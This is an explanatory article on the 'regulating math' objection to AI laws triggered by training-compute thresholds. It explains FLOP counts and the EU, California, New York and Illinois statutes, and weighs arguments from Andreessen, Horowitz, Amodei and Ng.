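# The "regulating math" objection to AI rules based on computing thresholds

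## What a FLOP is and what the laws that count them require

The "regulating math" objection is a criticism of AI laws that apply to a developer once training a model takes more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The number is usually 10^26 (a one followed by 26 zeros) in American laws and 10^25 in the European Union. Critics, among them the investor Marc Andreessen and the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, say these laws regulate mathematics, or a technology with countless uses, when they should regulate harmful conduct. Defenders answer that the number only identifies the very large and costly training runs of a few companies, and that the duties fall on those companies.

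Both sides often argue with only a vague idea of what the threshold measures and what happens to a company that exceeds it, so this section explains the unit and the statutes first.

### Operations and operations per second

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. The format works like scientific notation, in which 6,250 is written as 6.25 × 10^3, but uses powers of two instead of ten. It stores the digits separately from the position of the point. Because the point can move, or "float", a few bytes can hold a very large number or a very small one. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, compares computing to using an abacus, where the amount of compute is roughly the number of times the beads move.

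Training an AI model consists of an enormous number of these steps. A model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, and during training the computer adjusts them little by little as it works through the data. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, define training compute as the total number of operations in this process. A machine's speed is a different quantity, measured in operations per second, or FLOP/s. The two are easy to confuse in writing because "FLOPs" is the plural of FLOP, while "FLOPS" is an old abbreviation for FLOP/s.

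Heim and Koessler use the A100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, to show how a chip's speed relates to the total number of operations it performs. The A100 can perform 312 trillion operations a second in a number format common in AI work. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one A100 at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, used both quantities. It required reports from companies that trained a model with a total of more than 10^26 operations, and separately from anyone who had a computing cluster faster than 10^20 operations per second. Heim and Koessler point out that the cluster requirement applied to possessing the hardware, whatever its owner did with it. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to carry out 10^26 operations. A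 slower cluster could reach the same total by running for longer, and its owner would then have to report the training but not the cluster.

The thresholds in the EU's AI Act and in the state laws of California, New York and Illinois all count total operations. They do not limit how fast a computer may be, and owning a powerful computer does not by itself make anyone subject to these laws.

### From a model's size to a number of chips

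Developers can estimate the total before they start. For the type of model behind today's chatbots there is a rule of thumb, which OpenAI researchers popularised in 2020:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. The 6 is roughly the number of operations training takes per parameter for each token. To process a token, the computer uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. It then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, or four more. The rule leaves out some smaller computations, and in models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only those parameters count.

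A model with 10^12 parameters (a trillion) and 1.7 × 10^13 training tokens (17 trillion) therefore takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 1.02 × 10^26, operations to train. This is just over the American threshold. Halving either the number of parameters or the number of tokens would bring the total well under it.

At full speed, an A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations a week, so reaching 10^26 would take roughly 530,000 chip-weeks. That is about ten thousand years for a single chip, or between ten and eleven weeks for 50,000 chips. No real run reaches full speed, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. A real run therefore needs two or three times as many chip-weeks, though newer chips are several times faster than the A100. The full-speed figure of 530,000 chip-weeks is about 89 million chip-hours, which would cost about $100 million at a rental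 price of a little over a dollar an hour.

There was no standard method for making such estimates when Heim and Koessler wrote, and they concede that this ambiguity could cause problems for a regulator. They do not think the details matter much, because the compute used to train the largest models was growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, an error of 20% corresponds to some seven weeks of growth, and the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds to about twenty months. This is a fair answer for the industry as a whole, but a company whose estimate is 0.95 × 10^26 FLOP could still be unsure whether it has crossed the American threshold of 10^26.

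A larger disagreement is over which operations to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first run on the bulk of the data. They argue that later stages, such as fine-tuning on selected examples, typically added about 1%, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, and that developers repeat these stages so often that constantly re-measuring the total would be impractical. Those figures predate companies' heavy spending on reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and learns from its score, so the case for ignoring it has weakened. The state laws count fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. *Recital 111*, part of the AI Act's explanatory preamble, also mentions the computing used to make synthetic training data, which the state definitions do not, so the same model can have a higher official total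 in the EU than in California.

### The wording of the statutes

The European Commission's text of *Article 3* of the AI Act defines the Act's unit of computation, the floating-point operation, as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", and describes the number format as an integer of fixed precision scaled by an exponent. The EU amended the Act in 2026 with a package called the Digital Omnibus, but the amended version in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* has the same definition.

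So a critic who says that European law counts mathematical operations is quoting it accurately. The definition is arguably broader than necessary because it includes "assignment", the programmer's word for storing a value. The usual estimates, including the rule of thumb above, count additions and multiplications but not storage. The European definition covers only floating-point numbers, while the American texts say "integer or floating-point operations", which also includes training in whole-number arithmetic. Heim and Koessler note that most training now uses floating-point numbers but that this could change.

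California, New York and Illinois do not define an operation, but they do define broader terms that rely on it. In the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, a "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. To count as a foundation model, a model must have learned from broad data, be meant to produce general rather than specialised output, and be adaptable to many different tasks. A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained or begun to train a frontier model, and who has used or intends to use that much computing. A company that intends to use that much can therefore come under the law on the first day of a training run.

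The same definition excludes most of the industry. Someone who uses a little computing to adapt another company's model has not used 10^26 operations and so is not a frontier developer. Neither is a business that only uses or hosts a model or builds an application on it, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains for New York's nearly identical wording.

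### What follows from crossing the line

In each of these laws, the operation count is the trigger that brings someone under the rule, and the duty is what the rule then requires of them. The table lists both for the main laws and proposals.

| Law | Training compute | Further test | Main duties | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Over 10^26 | None | Notify the government of training; report on security and safety tests | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
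| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 | None, but the provider may contest the result | Notify the Commission; test the model; assess and reduce risks; report serious incidents; secure the model | In force; these duties have applied since August 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | Over 10^26 | Computing cost over $100 million | Safety plan and shutdown capability before training; no release at unreasonable risk; outside audits | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
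| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties | Publish a safety framework and model reports; report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 | As SB 53 | As SB 53, with faster incident reports and a filed disclosure statement | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 | As SB 53 | As New York, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

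The executive order mainly required companies to give the government information. They had to report current or planned training above the computing threshold, how they protected the model weights (the trained parameters) from theft, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. According to Heim and Koessler, companies also had to report what they had done about the problems found during red-teaming.

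In the EU, the compute threshold has a weaker legal effect than critics sometimes assume. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and therefore to pose systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) says a provider can rebut the presumption by demonstrating from the model's capabilities that it poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and it can change the threshold as technology develops. As of July 2026, the threshold was still 10^25.

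The duties attached to the European presumption are the heaviest now in force. *Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents without undue delay; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The duty to mitigate obliges a company to act on what it finds. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* adds a duty to notify the Commission, and lists lighter duties for every provider of a general-purpose model, such as technical documentation and a copyright policy.

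SB 1047, the California bill that made "regulating math" a familiar complaint, would have gone further than any American law since. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, its threshold was 10^26 operations and a computing cost above $100 million at average cloud prices, or the fine-tuning of such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. A state body would have set the compute figure from 2027. Before training, the developer would have needed a written safety and security protocol, protection against theft, and the ability to shut the model down completely. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill would have barred release if the risk of such harm was unreasonable. It would also have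 required yearly outside audits and let the state's attorney general sue. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, in part because it regulated models by their cost and size.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, dropped the shutdown requirement and the bar on release. It has two tiers, the first of which covers every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. When these developers release a new model, they must publish a short report listing their website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

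The heavier tier applies to developers that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they test for dangerous capabilities, how they respond to any they find, how they secure unreleased weights and when they call in outside assessors. The statute defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape from human control. It does not specify how safe a model must be. Each company sets its own standard, which the attorney general enforces through civil penalties, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters'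 *SB 53* (2025).

California also requires an annual review of its threshold. Starting in 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Its recommendations go to the legislature, which would have to amend the law to adopt them.

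New York adopted most of this. Its RAISE Act originally had a $100 million cost test as well, but the state dropped it when aligning its definitions with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and the amendment that rewrote it in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Incident reports are due within 72 hours. The enacted wording in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state for academic research. Its penalties apply only to the large developers and can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

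Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the first state act to require independent third-party audits of compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor checks whether the company has met the act's requirements, including that it follow its own framework, and the company must publish a redacted copy of the report.

No federal compute threshold for frontier models is in force. The Trump administration's executive order on them sets up a voluntary scheme and lets the director of the National Security Agency set the figure, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The firm put the number of models above 10^26 FLOP at only a handful in 2026, with about 30 projected by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A proposed federal statute, the Great American AI Act, would require frameworks and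 transparency reports much like those the states require, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

### Whether any of these laws forbids a training run

None of the six sets a maximum. Under every one of them, a company may train a model with 10^27 or 10^30 operations if it meets the duties that apply at that size. Even SB 1047 set only conditions on training and applied its prohibition to use or release. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Commission can make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the European market, but that power does not extend to training.

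The provision closest to a ban appears in the New York and Illinois laws but not in California's. It bars a large frontier developer from acting to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. Taken by itself, this makes it unlawful to develop a model above a certain number of operations without first filing with a state office and paying it, which a critic could reasonably call a requirement to get permission to compute.

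The filing is hard to equate with a licence. The Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires it to give the company's name, addresses, principal owners and three contact persons, and New York's act requires the same. Neither act requires the developer to describe the planned training run or gives the office a ground for refusing a complete statement. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, for a company with revenue above $500 million. Someone who expects the filing to grow into a licence could cite the New York office's power to adopt further rules, but the additions the act specifically mentions are requirements to report or publish information.

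## What "regulating math" can mean

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), has used the word "math" to argue against AI regulation since 2023. He has made several different points with it, and only some of them apply to laws based on computing thresholds.

### Andreessen's statements

Andreessen's June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* calls AI math to argue that it has no motives. Evolution shaped animals to compete for survival, he wrote, but AI is not alive: "It is math – code – computers, built by people, owned by people" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). Even if Andreessen is right that AI has no motives, people can misuse a model, and a model can fail dangerously by accident. His argument therefore does little to settle whether developers should have legal duties.

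He made a political claim the same year. Hays (2024), in *The CEO of Anthropic blasts VC Marc Andreessen's argument*, quotes him as writing that "'Regulation' of AI (math) is the foundation of a new totalitarianism." The argument depends on equating AI with math. Readers who accept this will picture a government policing calculation, and perhaps thought, while others will see only a warning about regulating an industry.

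In his best-known version, a post from March 2024, he wrote, "Restricting AI means restricting math, software, and chips". Taken literally, this is close to true. Training a model takes all three, so a government that wanted to restrict training would have to act on somebody's calculations, code or hardware. The United States was already restricting hardware, having limited exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. But he gives no reason in the post why restricting these things must be wrong, so readers have to supply their own, which the word "math" makes easy.

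Andreessen had given a fuller reason two months earlier, in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen. In the transcript, Conversations with Tyler's *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism* (2024), he argues that governments should not regulate AI as a technology, just as they did not regulate microchips, operating systems or databases. He says they should "regulate the use cases", which existing law mostly covers. For example, a company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell any new drug, including one designed by AI.

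Cowen also asked Andreessen about President Biden's Executive Order 14110, then three months old, which included a threshold of 10^26 operations. Andreessen, the most prominent critic of "restricting math", called the order's directives "quite benign". He said officials had discussed much worse ideas while drafting it, and his main complaint was that it invited some 15 agencies to claim authority over AI in undefined ways. He did not mention the threshold.

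His firm, a16z, has kept to the distinction between a technology and its uses. In its policy newsletter, it objects to state laws that impose paperwork on "how AI models are built" and says states should target harmful uses such as fraud. Andrew Ng, who has used the phrase "a piece of math" to make a similar argument, also wants the law to regulate applications.

### The White House meetings of May 2024

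Much of the slogan's later fame comes from Andreessen's account of what officials told him in private. He and his partner Ben Horowitz met senior White House staff in May 2024, and he described the visit that December on the journalist Bari Weiss's podcast. He said he told the officials that nobody can restrict math because it is already out in the world. By his account, they replied that the government had classified entire areas of physics during the Cold War and taken them out of the research community, and that it would do the same to the math underneath AI if it decided it had to. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) reported that he found the meetings "absolutely horrifying" and that they played a key role in his endorsement of Donald Trump.

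Horowitz gave his own account in February 2026, published as a lightly edited transcript in *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (AWG, 2026). He said he told the official that regulating models is regulating math: "Either you're outlawing parts of math or you're saying you can't do enough math." In his telling, the official answered, "Yes, we can do that," and added that the government had done it with nuclear physics in the 1940s and that some of the material was still secret.

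The two men agree on the core of the exchange but differ on its scope. Andreessen spoke of whole branches of physics going dark, and Horowitz only of nuclear physics. Memories of a meeting normally differ this much. Neither account describes a plan. In Horowitz's version, an official says the government has a power, and in Andreessen's, the officials say they would use it if they had to.

Andreessen also made a second claim about the visit, the one that others have disputed in public. In a recording played on The Ezra Klein Show's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025), he says officials told him that AI would belong to "two or three large companies" under direct government control, and that there would be no start-ups. Klein put this to Ben Buchanan, Biden's former special adviser on AI. Buchanan said he had met Andreessen once and remembered him raising concerns about start-ups and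 competition. He did not say whether anyone had made the remark, but pointed to the administration's record, including a long section on competition in the executive order and a July 2024 report that found no evidence yet for restricting models with downloadable weights.

On her podcast, Weiss asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, about Andreessen's account, according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. TechCrunch reported that Altman said he had been in meetings with the administration and other companies and had never heard a plan to let only a few companies build AI. His statement covers the meetings he attended, and Andreessen was describing a different one.

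Neither Buchanan nor Altman was answering the story about physics, so no one outside a16z has confirmed or contradicted it. In remarks quoted in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, the founders named Jeff Zients, the chief of staff, among the White House officials they met, but Horowitz did not say which official made the comparison. The account returned to the news in March 2026, when David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, reposted the video with the word "True". Sacks added that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy group. Sacks had backed Trump in 2024 and did not work in the Biden White House, so his endorsement is weak evidence for the account.

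An official may well have made the remark, because the history behind it is partly real. But the remark is weak evidence of policy. Two months after the meeting, the same administration published its report on open models, which recommended no restrictions on them, let alone on the mathematics they use.

### What the speakers stand to gain

A person's interests matter more when readers have to take their word for what happened, as with the meetings, than they do for the argument about laws, which anyone can check.

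Andreessen and Horowitz run the largest American venture capital firm by assets under management, according to AWG. It has put billions of dollars into scores of AI companies, including OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Hays. Andreessen has also sat for years on the board of Meta, which has released the weights of many of its models. The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump* reports that he gave at least $4.5 million to political groups supporting Trump in 2024. The same page discloses that he and his wife were early investors in The Free Press, which publishes Weiss's podcast. So he has money in a few companies large enough to cross the threshold of 10^26 operations, and in many start-ups that will never reach it but may depend on models from companies that do.

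In Stratechery's 2023 *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, the host told Andreessen that venture capitalists find it hard not to "talk one's book", meaning to argue for whatever raises the value of their investments. Andreessen answered that his firm is a regulated investment adviser and that he tries not to bring up specific companies. His answer addresses the promotion of particular companies, but a general argument against regulation can help a whole portfolio without naming any company in it.

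Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist during the fight over California's SB 1047 in 2024. Ng runs a fund that starts AI companies, and he joined Amazon's board that year.

Defenders of the thresholds also have interests at stake. Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, one of the developers the thresholds are meant to cover, and the company was worth $19 billion when Hays wrote. Some start-ups suspect that large AI companies favour regulation because it keeps smaller rivals out. Weiss put this to Altman, who said he wanted rules only for new and untested work at the frontier. Buchanan told Klein that the leading companies had not asked for the duty to share their safety tests with the government and that not all were pleased by it. He was defending his own work, but the design of the later laws supports his account. Their duties begin at 10^26 operations, and most of them only at $500 million in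 revenue, so they fall on Anthropic and OpenAI and spare nearly every start-up.

### Four things the word can cover

The "math" in "regulating math" can mean mathematical truths, publishing algorithms, performing calculations, or using calculations to make a product. The law treats each of these differently.

**Mathematical truths.** Training a model uses the chain rule of calculus to calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the model's errors. No legislature can repeal the chain rule, and no AI law in force stops anyone from learning, proving or teaching it. Patent law also leaves such truths free. In *Diamond v. Diehr* (1981), the US Supreme Court let inventors patent a process for curing rubber that used a well-known equation to decide when to open the mould, but everyone else remained free to use the equation for other purposes.

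The real exception, which the White House official reportedly had in mind, is a category in American law called Restricted Data. It dates from 1946 and covers information about designing and manufacturing nuclear weapons and producing their fuel. According to a podcast transcript on The Portal Wiki, such information is "born secret". If somebody with no government job works out a relevant idea at a café table and writes it down, the idea is immediately classified without any agency acting. A calculation about a bomb's design can therefore be secret in itself.

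The law on Restricted Data controls knowledge itself, and it is still in force. For a time it also went beyond weapons, since the United States kept its research on controlled nuclear fusion secret until 1958. Horowitz wonders whether this kind of secrecy slowed fundamental physics as a whole, but he says he does not know what the government classified and gives no example. He does point out that it failed to keep the bomb from the Soviet Union, whose spies obtained the design. No comparable law exists for AI. Restricted Data covers information because of its subject, however little arithmetic went into it, whereas a compute threshold depends on the amount of arithmetic and does not restrict ideas.

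**Publishing algorithms.** An algorithm is a procedure for calculating something, and researchers publish new ones for training AI every day. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 allow this, as will the New York and Illinois acts that take effect in January 2027. American export rules can treat explaining a controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but they generally don't cover information that is already public. Broader restrictions would also have to contend with court decisions that treat computer code as speech.

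Publishing a model's weights differs from publishing a description of how to train it, because the weights are the product of training. A developer in California that releases the weights of a frontier model must publish a report on it, as it would if it sold access to the model. *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker* (Confino, March 2024) shows how easily people confuse the two kinds of publication. It covers a quarrel over open and closed AI in which one participant asked, "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?" The comparison with nuclear secrets was therefore circulating among investors two months before the White House meetings.

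**Performing calculations.** No AI law in force imposes duties merely for doing arithmetic. A laboratory could spend 10^26 operations simulating the climate without falling under any of these laws, and so could a company running a finished model for its customers. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 2 × 10^12 operations to process each token, so it reaches 10^26 operations after about 50 trillion tokens of questions and answers. That total creates no duty in California, and in the EU it could matter only if the company trained another model on the output.

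While it was in force, Biden's executive order came closer to regulating math, because its reporting rule for fast computing clusters applied whatever their owners did with them. Outside AI, the clearest case of a state forbidding a kind of calculation is probably China's 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining. Miners run the same mathematical function repeatedly until it gives a suitable result. The Chinese government was concerned about finance and electricity, and nobody seems to have thought it was banning the function.

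The laws with thresholds apply to **making a product by calculation**. Andreessen himself described training to Cowen as feeding a machine, ideally, all the information humans have generated and letting it build "a giant matrix of numbers". The result is a file that a company can copy, sell, lose to thieves or put on the internet. The law already deals with other files made of numbers. A digital recording of a song, for example, is a long list of numbers, and copyright law restricts copying it.

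Critics who say that SB 53 or the AI Act regulates math are right in the sense that these laws put duties on companies that make a certain product by doing a great deal of arithmetic, but the laws don't restrict what anyone may know, prove or publish about mathematics. Most of the alarm in Andreessen's word "totalitarianism" depends on the assumption that they do.

Andreessen's remark that the math is already out in the world is a good argument against trying to suppress published methods. It fails against computing thresholds because a training run of 10^26 operations also takes tens of thousands of chips for months, and those chips cost money and are hard to hide.

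### Amodei's reply

Hays reports that Amodei answered Andreessen at a conference in San Francisco in November 2024 by asking, "Isn't your brain just math?" Amodei said that neurons add up signals, which is also math. By Andreessen's reasoning, he said, "we shouldn't be afraid of Hitler, it's just math. The whole universe is math."

The argument is that if being math were enough to put something beyond fear or regulation, then brains and everything people do with them would be beyond fear or regulation too. Nobody believes that, so being math cannot be enough.

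Amodei is right that calling something math does not exempt it from the law, though a critic might object that the comparison is loose. Scientists can describe a neuron with equations, but they can also describe a river that way, and that does not make the river mathematics. A trained model does actually work by multiplying and adding numbers. This objection is fair, but the case against the exemption does not depend on any claim about brains or the universe. Fraudulent accounts consist entirely of arithmetic, and prosecutors still bring charges over them.

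Amodei's example does not, however, answer the position Andreessen had put to Cowen. The world had reason to fear Hitler because of what he did and ordered others to do. Laws against murder apply to acts, and no state requires people to register once their brains have performed a certain number of calculations. A critic can accept everything Amodei said, including that AI is like a brain, and still argue that the law should wait for harmful conduct or a dangerous use, as it does with people, rather than regulate the computation.

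Amodei was objecting to the use of "just math" to dismiss the risks of AI, not defending a particular threshold. He granted that the models of the day were "not smart enough" and not autonomous enough to pose much serious danger. He expected that to change as companies built agents, systems that act on a person's behalf with little supervision. According to Hays, Anthropic had backed SB 1047, but the observation that brains compute is not enough to justify a threshold based on counting operations.

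### The argument in numbered steps

The objection is at its strongest without any claim that math is sacred or harmless. It can then take this form:

1. A compute threshold makes a developer's duties depend on how much arithmetic the developer does.
2. Arithmetic serves harmless and harmful ends alike, so the amount of it does not show danger.
3. Law should attach to harmful conduct or to risky uses, and not to general-purpose means.

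Therefore, compute thresholds are the wrong kind of rule.

The claim that duties depend on the amount of arithmetic is true of the laws now in force, with some qualifications. Only arithmetic used in training counts, and only for models meant for a wide range of tasks. In the EU a provider can contest the resulting classification, and in California the heavier duties also depend on revenue. In most of these laws, the amount of arithmetic is the condition that separates a frontier model from other models, though a defender can say that it is one condition among several.

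The fact that arithmetic can serve any purpose does not make the amount of it uninformative about danger. Cash serves both honest and dishonest ends, yet American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 because lawmakers thought large sums were worth a closer look. Whether very large training runs deserve one for a similar reason depends on how closely the size of a run tracks what the resulting model can do, which has to be settled by evidence rather than by the nature of arithmetic.

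Most of the disagreement is over the principle that law should apply to conduct or uses, which is less clear than it looks. The law usually punishes harmful conduct after the harm, but it can regulate a risky use long before any harm occurs. Andreessen's own example is the FDA, which regulates in advance by making a company prove that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. That is far more demanding than anything in SB 53. Someone who wants AI law to apply to uses might therefore want less of it, or might only want it to fall on other people, such as the firms that build products on a model.

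How the steps support each other also depends on how strictly one takes that principle. If the law may never attach duties to a general-purpose means, thresholds are wrong even if they pick out dangerous models perfectly, and the claim about danger is unnecessary. If the law may do so when the means is a reliable sign of danger, the objection holds only if the number of operations is not such a sign. Critics tend to move between the two versions. Data on models could refute the milder version but not the strict one. One can test the strict version by asking whether people accept it elsewhere, for example for explosives, aircraft or dangerous germs, where the law often sets conditions on having or making a thing before anyone misuses it.

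Andreessen's talk of totalitarianism relies on a premise about liberty that is independent of the three numbered steps: computing and sharing code are protected freedoms, so a government needs a strong justification before it burdens them. A person could agree that large training runs are dangerous and that the law may regulate means, and still think the state needs a strong justification to interfere with what people do on their own computers. A person could also think thresholds are badly designed without believing that anyone has a right to train a frontier model.

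The premise is most plausible for ideas. Horowitz told AWG that "restricting knowledge" was a very dangerous idea in general, and few people would disagree when the knowledge is a theorem or a published method. The premise needs more argument when applied to the freedom of a company with $500 million in revenue to spend $100 million on computing without publishing a safety plan. It also needs an account of what counts as a burden. Horowitz complained to the official that regulating models can mean "saying you can't do enough math", which would describe a cap on training. No law with a compute threshold has set such a cap, so the freedom at stake under the present laws is the freedom to train above the threshold without having to report, test or publish.

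## Should law govern a technology or its applications?

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and the online-course company Coursera, has argued in more detail than most critics that law should govern the uses of a technology rather than the technology itself. He mainly compares AI models to electric motors.

### Ng's electric motor

Ng presented the comparison to the US Senate in December 2023, weeks after President Biden's executive order introduced a compute threshold. The *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* describes Nikola Tesla's alternating-current motor as a technology, and a blender or electric car containing the motor as an application. Ng argues that motors have so many uses that a regulator can hardly judge them apart from a concrete use, but it can work out what might go wrong with a blender or a car and write rules for each.

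Ng applies the same division to AI. Ng counts a system as technology while engineers are testing it in a company's data centre and no end user can reach it. At that stage it is "essentially a piece of math that can be used for many different applications". It becomes an application when engineers use it to build software for a particular purpose, such as medical diagnosis.

Ng argues against thresholds by comparing AI models to motors. A 100-horsepower motor suits an electric car and a 2-horsepower motor suits a powerful blender, but either could go into a dangerous medical device, the machinery of a bioweapons laboratory or an armed drone. He therefore thinks the law should regulate medical devices, biological products and weapons rather than motors. Small and large AI models can likewise both give bad medical advice, produce disinformation or control weapons, so he considers a model's size,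 or the computing that went into it, a poor measure of its risk.

Ng added an argument about liability in *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024), a letter in his newsletter attacking California's SB 1047. If motor makers were liable for every harmful use of a motor, he wrote, they would close down or make motors too small to be useful. Such a law might prevent some guided bombs, but the public would lose blenders, electric cars and dialysis machines. He concluded that safety is a property of applications, not of technologies or models, and credited the point to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

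The liability argument fits the draft Ng was attacking better than the bill's final text. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, explain that amendments tied the developer's duty to "reasonable care", which American tort law already expects of companies whose products could hurt people. A motor manufacturer that takes reasonable care is not normally liable when a stranger uses its motor in a bomb. Critics still had a point about uncertainty, since nobody had settled what reasonable care required of a company training a frontier model.

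### What Ng concedes

Ng grants that a 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, and that people can build more dangerous things with larger motors. His examples show that a horsepower limit would miss some dangers, but they don't show that horsepower is useless to a regulator.

In those examples, the worst of the danger also comes from something other than the motor, such as a pathogen or a warhead, and any supplier could provide a replacement motor. The analogy holds for AI as long as the model is just as replaceable, but it weakens when the model supplies what an attacker lacked. For example, a sufficiently capable model could provide the necessary skill to someone who wants to break into a power company's computers but doesn't know how.

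Ng also accepts that the law may use size to decide how strict to be. He cites the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which is stricter with large employers than with small ones. For example, it exempts firms with ten or fewer workers from most of its injury record-keeping requirements. Ng would likewise apply stricter rules to applications with more users, because a chatbot with 100 million users creates more risk than a research project with 100, and the company behind it can better afford to comply. The EU similarly places extra duties on online platforms that reach 45 million monthly users.

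So Ng does not object to numerical proxies in general. The number of users is itself a proxy, and a sensible one for disinformation, which does more harm the further it spreads. It is a bad proxy for help with weapons, where one user may be enough to cause serious harm. The number of users is also zero while a developer is still testing a model, so a rule based on it would not apply until release.

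### Laws that count horsepower, weight and quantity

Ng's conclusion that the law should not regulate motors is easy to check against existing rules, many of which depend on an engine's power, a machine's weight or the amount of a chemical.

| Rule | Trigger | Who has the duty | Does the use matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU motorcycle licences | Engine power above 11 kilowatts, and again above 35 | The rider | Yes: the licence is for riding on public roads |
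| US registration of recreational drones | Weight above 250 grams | The owner | Yes: the owner must register before flying outdoors |
| US emission limits for off-road diesel engines | Engine power, in bands with different limits | The engine maker | Little, though ships and locomotives have their own rules |
| US efficiency standards for electric motors | Horsepower, which sets the required efficiency | The motor maker | Little |
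| EU rules on explosives precursors | Concentration of the chemical | Sellers and members of the public | Partly: professional users are exempt |
| US accident-prevention rule for hazardous chemicals | Quantity in one process, such as 10,000 pounds of anhydrous ammonia | The site's operator | Little, though farmers may hold ammonia as fertiliser |

The motorcycle and drone rules regulate use. An enthusiast doesn't need a licence to build a powerful motorcycle and keep it in the garage. But officials still look at the engine to decide who may ride, and Ng calls this sort of measurement flawed.

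The rules on engines and motors regulate a technology, and the efficiency standards come very close to Ng's own example. These standards cover many industrial electric motors between 1 and 500 horsepower, and manufacturers must meet them before sale, whether the motor will drive a pump, a fan or a conveyor belt. Regulating the motor makes sense here because it wastes electricity whatever it drives. Ng could fairly answer that these rules address a shortcoming of the motor itself, and that no government treats a large motor as a potential weapon.

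Governments do treat some chemicals that way. The precursors on the EU's list have ordinary uses in cleaning and gardening, but members of the public may not buy them above set concentrations, because terrorists have made bombs from them. The American ammonia rule addresses accidents. An operator with more ammonia than the limit must analyse the worst possible release, run a prevention programme and plan for emergencies, whether the ammonia cools a warehouse or goes into a factory's products.

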